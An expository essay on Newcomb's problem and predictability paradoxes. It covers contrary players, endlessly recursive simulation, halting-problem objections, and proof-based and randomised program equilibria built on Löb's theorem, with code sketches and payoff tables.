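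Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that even a predictor who uses a forecast secretly interacts with the player by acting on it, and the player might discover the forecast as a result. Scriven's insurance agent revealed the forecast by refusing to sell a policy. Newcomb's predictor acts on its forecast when it fills the box, so a player who could weigh the box or see the predictor's bank statement could learn the forecast without simulating anything.

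### Devices that receive the forecast

Ismael's example of a contrary device is a machine with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. No amount of computing power lets a predictor beat it, because the prediction must reach the machine before the machine acts. Ismael contrasts this with Scriven's version, in which the player simulates the predictor and speed becomes an issue.

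*The Open Universe*, by Ismael, presents the same situation as a bet. You can pay $1 for a chance to win $10,000 by predicting whether a switch will go up or down, but the switch receives your prediction and does the opposite, so you would lose every time. If you could seal your prediction in an envelope instead, and it couldn't reach the switch any other way, you would only need to know how the switch worked to win. Newcomb's predictor is in the same position as the bettor with the envelope, as long as the player can't calculate the forecast.

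Ismael also asks why a being who knew the whole past state of the world couldn't predict the machine anyway. Nothing inside the world can have that knowledge, because in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. Something that happens an hour from now can depend on events up to a light-hour away, and light from many of them hasn't reached the predictor yet. Something the predictor couldn't have observed could therefore still arrive and change the result.

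This would prevent a Newcomb predictor from being absolutely certain, but it needn't make the predictor unreliable. Dorst notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a machine can be insensitive to small differences, for example by flashing green whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with imperfect measurements could still know which light will come on. It could also predict a player without knowing the position of every particle in the player's brain, if the choice doesn't depend on such details.

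Dorst prefers a different explanation of why the predictor fails when it must reveal its forecast to the machine. Dorst defends the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future. What the machine will do therefore helps determine the laws, so a predictor with such a machine in its future can't already know the laws. Newcomb's problem doesn't require this large philosophical commitment, because the closed box hides the prediction. Dorst accepts that a perfect predictor and a contrary machine can coexist if nobody gives the machine the prediction.

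Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, see no need to deny that perfect predictors are possible. They compare the puzzle to a person who says, "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adds that you will hear this and therefore choose not to have eggs. The two claims contradict each other whether or not the world is deterministic. This seems enough to explain why a perfect predictor can't reveal a correct forecast to a working contrary machine, but it gives no reason to doubt that the same predictor could fill a closed box correctly.

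### Does the problem lie in the algorithm?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers connects the puzzle with the halting problem. According to Takács's summary in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, moving the predictor outside the world doesn't help if it still uses an algorithm that the player can run. The outside predictor gets the same answer as an inside one, and the player does the opposite. A closed box doesn't help either, because the player doesn't need any contact with the actual predictor.

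Rummens replies that other examples of the puzzle remain fully decidable. The predictor may have calculated the right answer and stored it in memory, and its only limit is that revealing the answer would make it false. Newcomb's predictor can be in this position if the player can't run its program, because it can then store a correct forecast and fill the box accordingly. But if the player can run the program to the end, the predictor can't use it to calculate a correct forecast.

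Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects to the comparison with the halting problem. The halting problem concerns what a program will do over an unlimited number of steps, but one can perfectly predict what it does in its first trillion steps by running it for that long. If the player must choose by a known time, the halting problem therefore gives no protection, because a predictor with enough extra steps can run the player up to the deadline.

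Takács agrees with Gijsbers and argues that the underlying difficulty is self-prediction. In one example, someone predicts how Jacob will vote and mails him the prediction, which he reads only after voting. Takács accepts that this prediction can be correct, but argues that the predictor still couldn't foresee their own calculations. Newcomb's predictor normally doesn't need to foresee its own, but it does when the player runs its program, because the player's choice then depends on what the predictor is about to conclude.

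## When the simulation never ends

A predictor with no step limit can find out what an ordinary player will do by running the player's program to the end. If the player's program starts by running the predictor, neither program ever gets to its answer. In the code below, run() executes a program and returns its output:

```
def predictor(code):
    return run(code)

def agent():
    forecast = predictor(my_code)
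    return 1 if forecast == 2 else 2
```

The game begins when world() calls predictor() on the player's text. After that:

1. predictor() starts a copy of agent() and waits for its output.
2. The copy's first line calls predictor() on the same text and waits for the forecast.
3. That call starts another copy of agent(), whose first line calls predictor() again.

After a thousand rounds, a thousand copies of agent() are still on their first line, and none has returned an answer. A real computer eventually runs out of memory, and Python by default stops with an error at about a thousand nested calls. With unlimited memory and no such limit, the calls would go on forever.

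If agent() includes a complete run of the predictor on the same text the predictor was given, the predictor's simulation of agent() never ends. Suppose the predictor finished after t steps. Those steps would include a complete run of agent(), and therefore a second complete run of the predictor. A deterministic program takes the same number of steps whenever it gets the same input, so the inner run would also take t steps. But the inner run is part of the outer one and must be shorter, so no finite t is possible.

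The programs would call each other forever even if the player weren't contrary. If we change the last line of agent() to "return forecast", the player does whatever the predictor forecasts, so either forecast would come true, but the programs still never produce one.

| Player | Forecasts that would come true | Does a full simulation finish? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box without running anything | One-boxing | Yes |
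| Runs the predictor and obeys the forecast | Either | No |
| Runs the predictor and does the opposite | Neither | No |

With more than two programs, the copies multiply. If three programs each simulate the other two, every copy starts two more, and the tenth level alone has 1,024 copies for each original program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations". Even if each copy skips each simulation with a small probability ε, it still starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. Newcomb's problem has only one player and one predictor, so the copies form a single chain, which a time limit, a random stopping rule or a search for proofs can cut short.

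### Marion

Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, describes a player called Marion who follows two rules:

- If she predicts that the opaque box is full, she takes both boxes.
- If she predicts that it is empty, she takes only the opaque box.

These rules make Marion a contrary player, although she wants to win money, not embarrass the predictor. She hopes that her willingness to take one box will lead the predictor to fill it, so that she can then take both.

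Slimepriestess describes the reasoning as a loop. If Marion takes both boxes, the predictor will have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. Marion knows this, so she takes one box. The predictor foresees that too and fills the box. Marion knows this as well, so she takes both again. Slimepriestess concludes that Marion can't win with these rules but can keep the predictor from winning, if the two are equally good at predicting. Slimepriestess adds that in the real world, small errors would build up with each round until one of them mispredicted the other.

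Two programs that must each simulate the other to the end will never finish, even if one runs on a computer a thousand times faster, so the endless simulation doesn't depend on the two having equal ability. If they have step limits, the outcome depends on those limits, as with the step counts in the previous section.

Marion's reasoning in the post also differs slightly from what the programs do, because Marion reaches a tentative answer in each round and then overturns it, whereas programs that simulate each other never reach one. A predictor could stop Marion's reasoning after any round and use the latest answer as its forecast, though Marion might then contradict it.

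A commenter objected that Newcomb's problem is about what the player does, regardless of how the player decides. On this view, a player powerful enough to foil the predictor is an exception to the problem, because the problem assumes that the player is predictable. That seems right about Marion as described so far. A predictor that meets few players like Marion can have an excellent record, but we can infer little from that record about how it would do against her.

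### A fallback for endless reasoning

Slimepriestess then adds a third clause, under which Marion takes only the opaque box if following her two rules would never halt. Slimepriestess calls this choice a Schelling point, a game theory term for an option that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out. The predictor foresees the fallback and fills the box, and Marion gets $1,000,000.

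Written as a program, the new Marion looks like this:

```
def patched_marion():
    if never_halts(predictor, original_marion):
        return 1
    forecast = predictor(my_code)
    return 1 if forecast == 2 else 2
```

The check in the second line must be about the original Marion, without the fallback. Suppose Marion instead asked whether the predictor would ever finish simulating her complete program. If the answer was no, she would take one box at once, so the simulation would finish. If the answer was yes, she would run the predictor, and the two would simulate each other forever. Either answer would be wrong, as in the proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

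With the check as written, the program can work. The original Marion never halts against a predictor that simulates to the end, so the patched Marion returns 1. The predictor's copy of her makes the same check and also returns 1. Marion could then work out that the box is full, and by her first rule she would take both. Slimepriestess answers that Marion has by then stopped trying to predict the predictor, because she found she couldn't get the last $1,000 that way.

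Another commenter raised two objections. One is that no general method can distinguish an endless loop from a very long one, so nobody can write never_halts() for all cases. In some easy cases, a program could detect an endless loop by watching for a call that contains an identical call to itself. If the code is deterministic and takes no outside input, such a call will never return. This check would catch the original Marion but miss a program that added one letter to the text at every level, because no two calls would be identical. The commenter suggested a timeout as an approximation, and someone else replied that Marion only needs to know whether the reasoning will finish in the time she has. But a timeout still can't distinguish slow calculations from endless ones.

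The commenter's other, more serious objection is that Marion already needs to know which fallback is best. Someone convinced by the case for two-boxing could write the same program with "return 2" in the third line. The predictor would foresee that too, and this version of Marion would collect $1,000. The $999,000 difference comes entirely from the choice of fallback, and her two original rules only add computation.

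Slimepriestess's rule is to move on to the best outcome that doesn't produce endless reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the player goes down the list of payoffs from $1,001,000 and stops at the first one where the forecast and the choice agree, which is $1,000,000. A one-boxer reasons in much the same way. A causal decision theorist would reject the rule because it treats the contents of a closed box as if they still depended on the choice.

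The fallback also works only against predictors that never finish. The original Marion does halt against the predictor that gives up simulating after a million steps and forecasts two-boxing. The patched Marion therefore skips the fallback, reads the forecast of two-boxing, and takes one box, which is empty. A player who took one box without any calculation would have won the million.

### Marion in the desert

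Slimepriestess also tries Marion on Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Marion is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. Marion's rules tell her not to pay if she expects a ride, and to pay if he would otherwise leave her there. The driver foresees that she won't pay and refuses, so she decides to pay, so he agrees, so she decides not to pay, and so on. With the fallback, she settles for the next best outcome, paying and getting out of the desert.

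But Marion pays in town, after the ride. By then she doesn't need to predict what the driver will do, so her reasoning ends without triggering the fallback, and her rules tell her to keep the $100. A driver who predicts well would foresee this and leave her in the desert. To get the ride, she has to stick to the fallback even when endless reasoning no longer triggers it.

Slimepriestess takes the opposite view in another example from the same post. An emperor throws people to bears, but only if he predicts that they will run. Marion has told him that she would stand still and let the bear kill her, but he doesn't believe her and throws her in. Slimepriestess says that Marion should now run, because the emperor has already made his prediction and nothing is left to loop. If that is a good reason to run, it should also be a good reason not to pay the $100, since the driver has already made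 his prediction by the time they reach town.

The post ends by claiming that a decision theory that reliably wins $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem is logically possible. This depends on the predictor. The contrary player wins that amount against a predictor that forecasts one-boxing when it runs out of steps. Nobody can win it against a predictor that is always right about the player, because the payoff requires a false forecast. Slimepriestess says in the comments that Marion can't get more than $1,000,000 from a nearly perfect predictor without losing the million.

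### Letting another program's halting decide

A player can also try to trap the predictor without running it. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will, a reader, Patrick Cruce, proposed picking a random program P, taking only the opaque box if P halts, and taking both if it doesn't. A predictor that simulates this player has to run P as well. If P never halts, the simulation never ends and the predictor never offers the player the boxes.

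Cruce hoped to use this to obtain a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that immediately determines whether any given program halts, which no program can do in general. If the predictor makes the offer, the player can infer that the simulation finished, and therefore that P halts, without running P. The player then takes one box and also gets $1,000,000.

Even if this worked, it wouldn't provide a halting oracle. An offer would show that P halts, but the player could confirm that without the predictor by running P for long enough. The hard part is finding out that a program will never halt, and the absence of an offer wouldn't show that, because the predictor might need only another minute.

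The scheme fails more simply if the predictor doesn't run P. A reader called Pengvado pointed out that the predictor can assume that P halts, fill the box, and make the offer. The player can no longer infer anything from the offer and has to run P. If P halts, the player takes one box, as predicted. If P doesn't halt, the player waits forever:

| | P halts | P never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor runs P first | Offer, then $1,000,000 | No offer |
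| Predictor assumes that P halts | Offer, then $1,000,000 after the player runs P | Offer, but the player never chooses |

In the bottom right cell, the opaque box holds a million dollars that the player never collects. Under the plan, the player takes both boxes if P never halts, but running P can't show that it never halts, so the player never reaches that step. Pengvado noted that nobody would ever find out that the predictor had been wrong. A player who got tired of waiting and took one box would win the million without learning whether P halts.

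Another reader suggested using a mathematical fact that the player doesn't know but could work out, such as whether the third digit of the exponent of the fiftieth Mersenne prime is even. (A Mersenne prime is a prime of the form 2^p − 1, where p is the exponent.) Pengvado replied that this doesn't save the player any work. A player who calculates the digit before choosing could have done so without a predictor. If the player leaves the calculation to the predictor, the predictor doesn't have to do it either, because it only needs to know how the player will pick the boxes.

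In 2018, a reader of Aaronson's post *Summer recapitulates life* proposed taking both boxes only if the predictor halts. As another reader replied, the predictor has already halted by the time it offers the choice. The plan therefore amounts to always taking both boxes, which is as easy to predict as any other form of two-boxing, and the player gets $1,000.

### Does the problem assume that halting is decidable?

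Some people conclude from such examples that Newcomb's predictor is logically impossible. In *Regarding Newcomb's experiment described in the book The Science of Freedom*, an exchange from 2024, a reader named Yoni Vas argues that the predictor contradicts itself because of the halting problem and Rice's theorem. Rice's theorem is about properties of what programs compute, such as returning 1, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide whether every given program has it.

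A version of Cruce's player shows why this applies to taking boxes. For any program P, we can construct a player that runs P and then takes one box. This player takes one box if and only if P halts. A predictor that could correctly predict, for every program, whether it takes one box could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

But Newcomb's predictor only has to be right about most of the players it meets, not about every program. Many programs are easy to predict, such as one that compares two sums of money and takes the action with the larger sum. A predictor can predict all of these correctly and still fail on a player that first runs an obscure program P.

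Vas anticipates the reply that we could make the player simple enough to predict, or impose a time limit. In Vas's view, this would show only that this particular situation leaves no room for free choice. That matters to Vas because the book uses Newcomb's problem to argue about free will and determinism, and a conclusion about everyone can't rest on a few easy cases. Vas accepts that the thought experiment could still teach us how a person should choose, which is enough for decision theory.

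The book's author, Michael Abraham, answers that if no such predictor can exist, this refutes determinism. That doesn't follow from the halting problem, because every step of an ordinary program is determined by the one before, and there is still no general method for telling whether such programs halt.

If the player has a deadline, the predictor doesn't need a general solution to the halting problem, because what a program does in a fixed number of steps is always predictable, as Syrakos pointed out. Requiring the player to choose within an hour or leave with nothing doesn't change the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers, since neither side's argument depends on having unlimited time to think.

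A contrary player with a faster computer can still make the forecast false before the deadline. In his answer to the 2018 reader, Aaronson considers the extreme case, in which the player can consult the predictor as an oracle and so get its answer in a single step. This leads to a contradiction. In the usual problem, the player has no such access, and the predictor is more powerful than the player.

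A commenter on the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem* gives three ways to avoid the contradiction. The player might be unable to run the predictor's program, the predictor might have a power that no computer has, such as a halting oracle, or the predictor might never finish simulating some players. In the last case, the commenter says, the predictor shouldn't have been able to make those players an offer. So if a player receives an offer, the predictor must have finished simulating that player, which is a much weaker assumption than that it can finish simulating every player.

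Simulations that never end could also make a predictor look more reliable than it is. Suppose a predictor starts simulating 1,000 people, gets stuck on 100 of them, and offers the game only to the other 900. It could be right about all 900 without being able to predict everyone.

### An endless description

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, find a different kind of regress, in the description of the problem. The player must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take in certain circumstances. Those circumstances include the player's having that very belief, so describing them means describing the belief again, and so on without end. They argue that the only way to stop the regress is to make two-boxing trivially correct. Otherwise a full description would be infinitely long, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

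This regress would arise even if the predictor had finished its work years ago, because it doesn't involve computation. But a description can refer to itself without containing a copy of itself. The program world() specifies the whole game in a few lines, including the fact that the forecast is about the choice made in that same game. Kleene's recursion theorem likewise shows that a finite program can use its own complete text. We can also complete the description by identifying the choice as the one this player will make in this room at noon.

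Maitzen and Wilson apply a similar argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma and conclude that nobody really understands the version played only once. Their conclusion seems a good reason to doubt the argument, since the rules of that game are simple enough to fit in a table with four cells.

### What a player gains by never stopping

A player can keep a simulating predictor from ever reaching a valid forecast by refusing to halt, but the player earns nothing by doing so. In world(), the prediction comes before the choice, so if the predictor gets stuck, the player never gets a turn and can't take even the visible $1,000. If the predictor makes the offer anyway and the player keeps computing, the player never takes any money from the boxes.

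Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt against each other. They consider only replies that halt when looking for a program's best reply. They also restrict the more general simulating programs they study so that none can gain an advantage by not halting.

To make money from an endless simulation, the player would need the copy to run forever while the original stops and takes the boxes. A deterministic program can't do both on the same input. The original can finish when the copy doesn't only if the two runs differ, for example because the predictor cuts the copy short or the two get different coin tosses. The predictor may then have to fill the box without a forecast, and the player's winnings depend on the predictor's policy for such cases.

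## Making mutual prediction come to an end

A player and a predictor that run each other start a chain of copies that ends only when one copy answers without starting another. A step limit guarantees that this happens, and a small random chance of stopping in each copy makes it practically certain. The two sides can also avoid the chain by reading each other's code and looking for proofs about it.

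### A step limit with a default action

Suppose each program spends 100 steps on its own work and gives the rest of its budget to the program it runs. A program that receives fewer than 100 steps returns a default answer, here one-boxing. The predictor starts with 500 steps, and the player does whatever the forecast says. Then:

1. The predictor runs a copy of the player with 400 steps.
2. That copy runs the predictor with 300 steps.
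3. This second predictor runs another copy of the player with 200 steps.
4. That copy runs the predictor with 100 steps.
5. This last predictor runs a third copy of the player with no steps, and the copy returns one-boxing.

The answer passes back up the chain unchanged, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The real player also one-boxes and wins $1,000,000. Changing only the default to two-boxing would make every program return two-boxing, and the player would win $1,000.

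A contrary player reverses the answer in every copy that has enough steps to run the predictor. The forecast then depends on how many copies fit into the predictor's budget:

| Predictor's budget | Copies of the player | Forecast for the obedient player | Forecast for the contrary player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| 500 | 3 | One-boxing | One-boxing |
| 700 | 4 | One-boxing | Two-boxing |

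Both programs now halt, but a contrary player with enough steps can still run the whole predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. This player earns $1,001,000 against the 500-step predictor and nothing against the 700-step one. Giving the predictor more steps doesn't make its predictions more reliable.

The organizers of a game can also punish slow programs. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that disqualified any program that ran too long. Many entrants wrote programs that only searched the opponent's code for a string that was supposed to signal cooperation. This is fast but unreliable, because a program can contain the string and defect anyway. Caspar Oesterheld, the researcher Filan interviews, thinks the winner of an earlier tournament used this trick.

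### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. The same idea works for Newcomb's predictor. In the code below, random() returns a number between 0 and 1, and e is a small number such as 0.01:

```
def grounded_predictor(code):
    if random() < e:
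        return 1
    return run(code)
```

Suppose this predictor faces the obedient player. It draws 0.43 and starts a copy of the player, which runs the predictor again. That second run draws 0.80 and starts another copy, which also runs the predictor. The third run draws 0.006, so it returns 1 without simulating anyone. That answer passes back up the chain, and the first run forecasts one-boxing.

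The probability of starting exactly k copies is (1 − e)^k × e, and the average number is (1 − e)/e, which is 9 copies for e = 0.1 and 99 for e = 0.01. The chain has no maximum length, but it ends with probability 1. At e = 0.01, the probability of 500 or more copies is about 0.7%.

The random stop makes the predictor slightly less accurate. At e = 0.01, a player who always two-boxes gets a full opaque box once in a hundred games and wins $11,000 on average instead of $1,000. A player who always one-boxes loses nothing, because the predictor's blind guess is one-boxing.

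Against a contrary player, let y be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It does so if it stops at once, or if it runs a copy of the player that has read a forecast of two-boxing. So

y = e + (1 − e)(1 − y), which gives y = 1/(2 − e).

At e = 0.01, y is about 50.3%. The real player runs the predictor with new random draws and may get a different forecast from the one used to fill the box. The player wins about $503,000 on average, roughly half of what a plain one-boxer gets.

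Filan finds the method wasteful because a smaller e makes the chain longer, even when every copy just passes along the same answer. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler, the software that translates a program for the machine, could skip most of this work by sampling the chain's length directly or by detecting that the length doesn't affect the answer.

### Searching for proofs

A search for proofs up to a fixed length always ends, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the player one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player one-boxes if it finds a proof that the box is full, and otherwise takes both boxes. Both searches succeed if their length limits are high enough, even though each side seems to need the other's proof first.

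The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also handle statements about programs and proofs, because one can encode these as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

*If PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can also prove P. So PA can't prove this statement for every P, even though we trust its proofs. If it could, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1.

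In the game, let P be "the player one-boxes and the box is full". The argument takes four steps:

1. By the player's code, if PA proves that the box is full, the player one-boxes.
2. By the predictor's code, if PA proves that the player one-boxes, the box is full.
3. A proof of P would give a proof of each half, so if P is provable, then P. PA can prove this by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

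The player collects $1,000,000, and neither side has run the other. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues apply this argument to two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument assumes that both sides can find proofs of any length. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit on proof length, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). As Oesterheld explains in the interview, the two sides can even have different limits, provided both limits are high enough.

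### Marion searches for a proof

Marion, the contrary player from the previous section, does much worse with her two original rules. In the comments on Slimepriestess's post, a reader called Multicore rewrote the game in terms of proofs:

- Marion takes both boxes if she finds a proof that the opaque box is full. Otherwise she takes only that box.
- The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that Marion one-boxes. Otherwise it leaves the box empty.

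Multicore thought that neither side would find a proof and that Marion would take an empty box. This is correct if both sides can search proofs of any length and PA proves only true statements. No real program could finish searching proofs of every length, so logicians imagine an oracle that reports whether a proof exists.

If Marion found a proof that the box was full, she would take both boxes. But the box is full only if the predictor has proved that she takes only one, and that proof would have to be correct. This is a contradiction, so Marion finds no such proof and takes only one box.

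The predictor can't prove that Marion will take only one box. If it had a proof, it would fill the box, and PA could prove this by writing out the predictor's proof and checking it line by line. Marion would then find the proof that the box is full and take both boxes, so the predictor would have proved something false. The predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty. Marion wins $0, although two-boxing would have earned her $1,000.

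### Would stronger axioms help the predictor?

Multicore also suggested a way to end the mutual prediction. Marion would search for proofs in PA, and the predictor would search in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA never proves a contradiction. The predictor might then find a proof that Marion can't.

This looks promising because Marion one-boxes only when her search fails, and it is hard to prove in PA that a search fails. LaVictoire and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but can't prove that there is no PA proof that it cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so ruling out such a proof would amount to proving PA's own consistency, which Gödel showed PA can't do. PA+1 can rule it out because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

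But PA+1 doesn't help against Marion. Suppose the predictor found a PA+1 proof that she one-boxes. Checking that proof line by line takes finitely many steps and doesn't require assuming the extra axiom, so PA could prove that the predictor finds it and fills the box. Marion would find that PA proof and take both boxes, so PA+1 would have proved something false. If PA+1 proves only true statements, the predictor therefore finds no proof, and Marion again gets $0. The same goes for any stronger set of true axioms that a program can list.

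Limiting Marion's search helps the predictor. Suppose she checks only proofs of up to k symbols. She still finds no proof that the box is full, for the same reason as before. But there are now only finitely many texts to check, so PA can prove that her search fails by going through them all. A predictor with a long enough search finds that proof using PA alone and fills the box. Marion takes it and wins $1,000,000. PA can now also prove that the box is full, but every such proof is too long for her to find.

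| Marion's search | Opaque box | Marion's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Empty | $0 |
| Limited, but much longer than the predictor's | Empty | $0 |
| Limited, and short enough for the predictor to prove that it fails | Full | $1,000,000 |

Marion takes only the opaque box in every row. More searching power costs her a million dollars because the predictor then cannot prove that she will one-box.

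The predictor may need a much higher limit on proof length than Marion's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that a proof that a search fails can be longer than the longest proof the search would have checked. How much longer it must be is an open question. They note that once searches have limits, moving to a stronger formal system no longer helps, and only a higher limit does.

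### Programs that cooperate with copies

In Newcomb's problem, a predictable one-boxer wins $1,000,000. Predictability can also pay when both sides are players with their own interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
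|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players simply choose, both therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other's text. One program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The programs always halt because they don't run each other and his language has no loops.

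Tennenholtz also shows that programs can enforce many other agreements. Each program follows the agreement if all the programs match, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one. Suppose the agreement is that one player always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.4. This unequal agreement is also an equilibrium, because the first player would get at most 1 by switching programs.

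Comparing texts is also fragile. Two programs that follow the same rule will both defect if one contains an extra space, or if one is written "if the texts match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate".

### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

LaVictoire and colleagues replace the comparison with a proof search. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each is the other's predictor, and both cooperate, by the four-step argument above. They can be written in different programming languages, because the proof depends only on what the programs do.

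No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, as long as PA proves only true statements. An opponent designed to do so can get the worst payoff. Suppose the opponent defects if it proves that FairBot cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. These are Marion's rules with different labels. If both programs can search without limit, neither finds a proof, so FairBot defects and gets 4 while the opponent cooperates and gets 0. A second FairBot in the opponent's place would have got 3.

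FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues think this is a mistake, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. In their example, a person with a cold decides whether to go out and infect others. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

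They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in PA+1, that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The stronger axioms do help here, because proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails, and PA+1 can prove that. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

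In the interview, Oesterheld is less certain that exploiting CooperateBot is wise when a clever opponent might have submitted it. The opponent could choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation.

LaVictoire and colleagues said that all their results would also hold for limited searches. Nobody had yet proved the limited versions, according to a correction added in 2021 to the longer version of the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014). Critch's theorem covers FairBot, but PrudentBot also has to prove that another program's search fails, and that proof may exceed PrudentBot's own limit.

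### What a program tries to prove

FairBot with a search limit is also called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell compare it with CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). With a long enough search, two DupocBots cooperate with each other and two CupodBots defect, even though CupodBot seems nicer because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

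Löb's theorem explains both results. For two CupodBots, let P be "both programs defect". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other defects, so it defects too. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable, so both defect. The theorem applies to both good and bad outcomes, so the result depends on which one the programs try to prove.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor leaves the opaque box empty only if it proves that the player two-boxes, and the player two-boxes only after proving that the opaque box is empty. Both find their proofs, so the player two-boxes and gets $1,000. Without those proofs, the opaque box would be full and the player would take only that box.

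Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates if their searches are long enough. They pointed out a gap in the argument from symmetry. The two programs are the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, but the labels are not swapped inside the part that checks proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two labels alike. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axioms don't specify which, so exchanging the labels throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's search for a proof that DupocBot defects succeeds.

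If both searches succeeded, CupodBot would defect after DupocBot had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and gets 4, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every search limit, however short. Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The proof settles the conjecture for their proof system.

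### Cooperation through simulation

Oesterheld's random-stopping program also achieves cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it copies that move. The random-stopping program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

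The probability of stopping, e, can't be too high. An opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability e and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3e on average. An opponent that cooperates gets 3, so defecting is no better as long as e is at most 2/3. With e = 0.01, the defector averages only 1.03.

The random-stopping program and the proof-based ones can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld shows that FairBot can prove that the random-stopping program will cooperate if FairBot does, because that program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. Löb's theorem then gives cooperation on both sides. PrudentBot needs a small change, since the random-stopping program occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot. With e = 0.01, PrudentBot must accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot 99% of the time. Programs can therefore cooperate even if their programmers never agreed on a method, which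 copy-matching doesn't allow.

With three players, simulating a single opponent may not be enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected out of greed or in response to a defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish. Simulating both opponents would solve this, but the number of copies would grow out of control.

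One solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold e. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened lists. For example, with e = 0.01 and a list that begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.004, the count is two. The program runs all the programs on the list that starts at 0.004, where the count is zero, and on the list that starts at 0.31, where the count is one. The count falls at each level of simulation, so the simulations must end.

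With a shared list, such programs can enforce any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit that player to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, programs relying on simulation can't enforce all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

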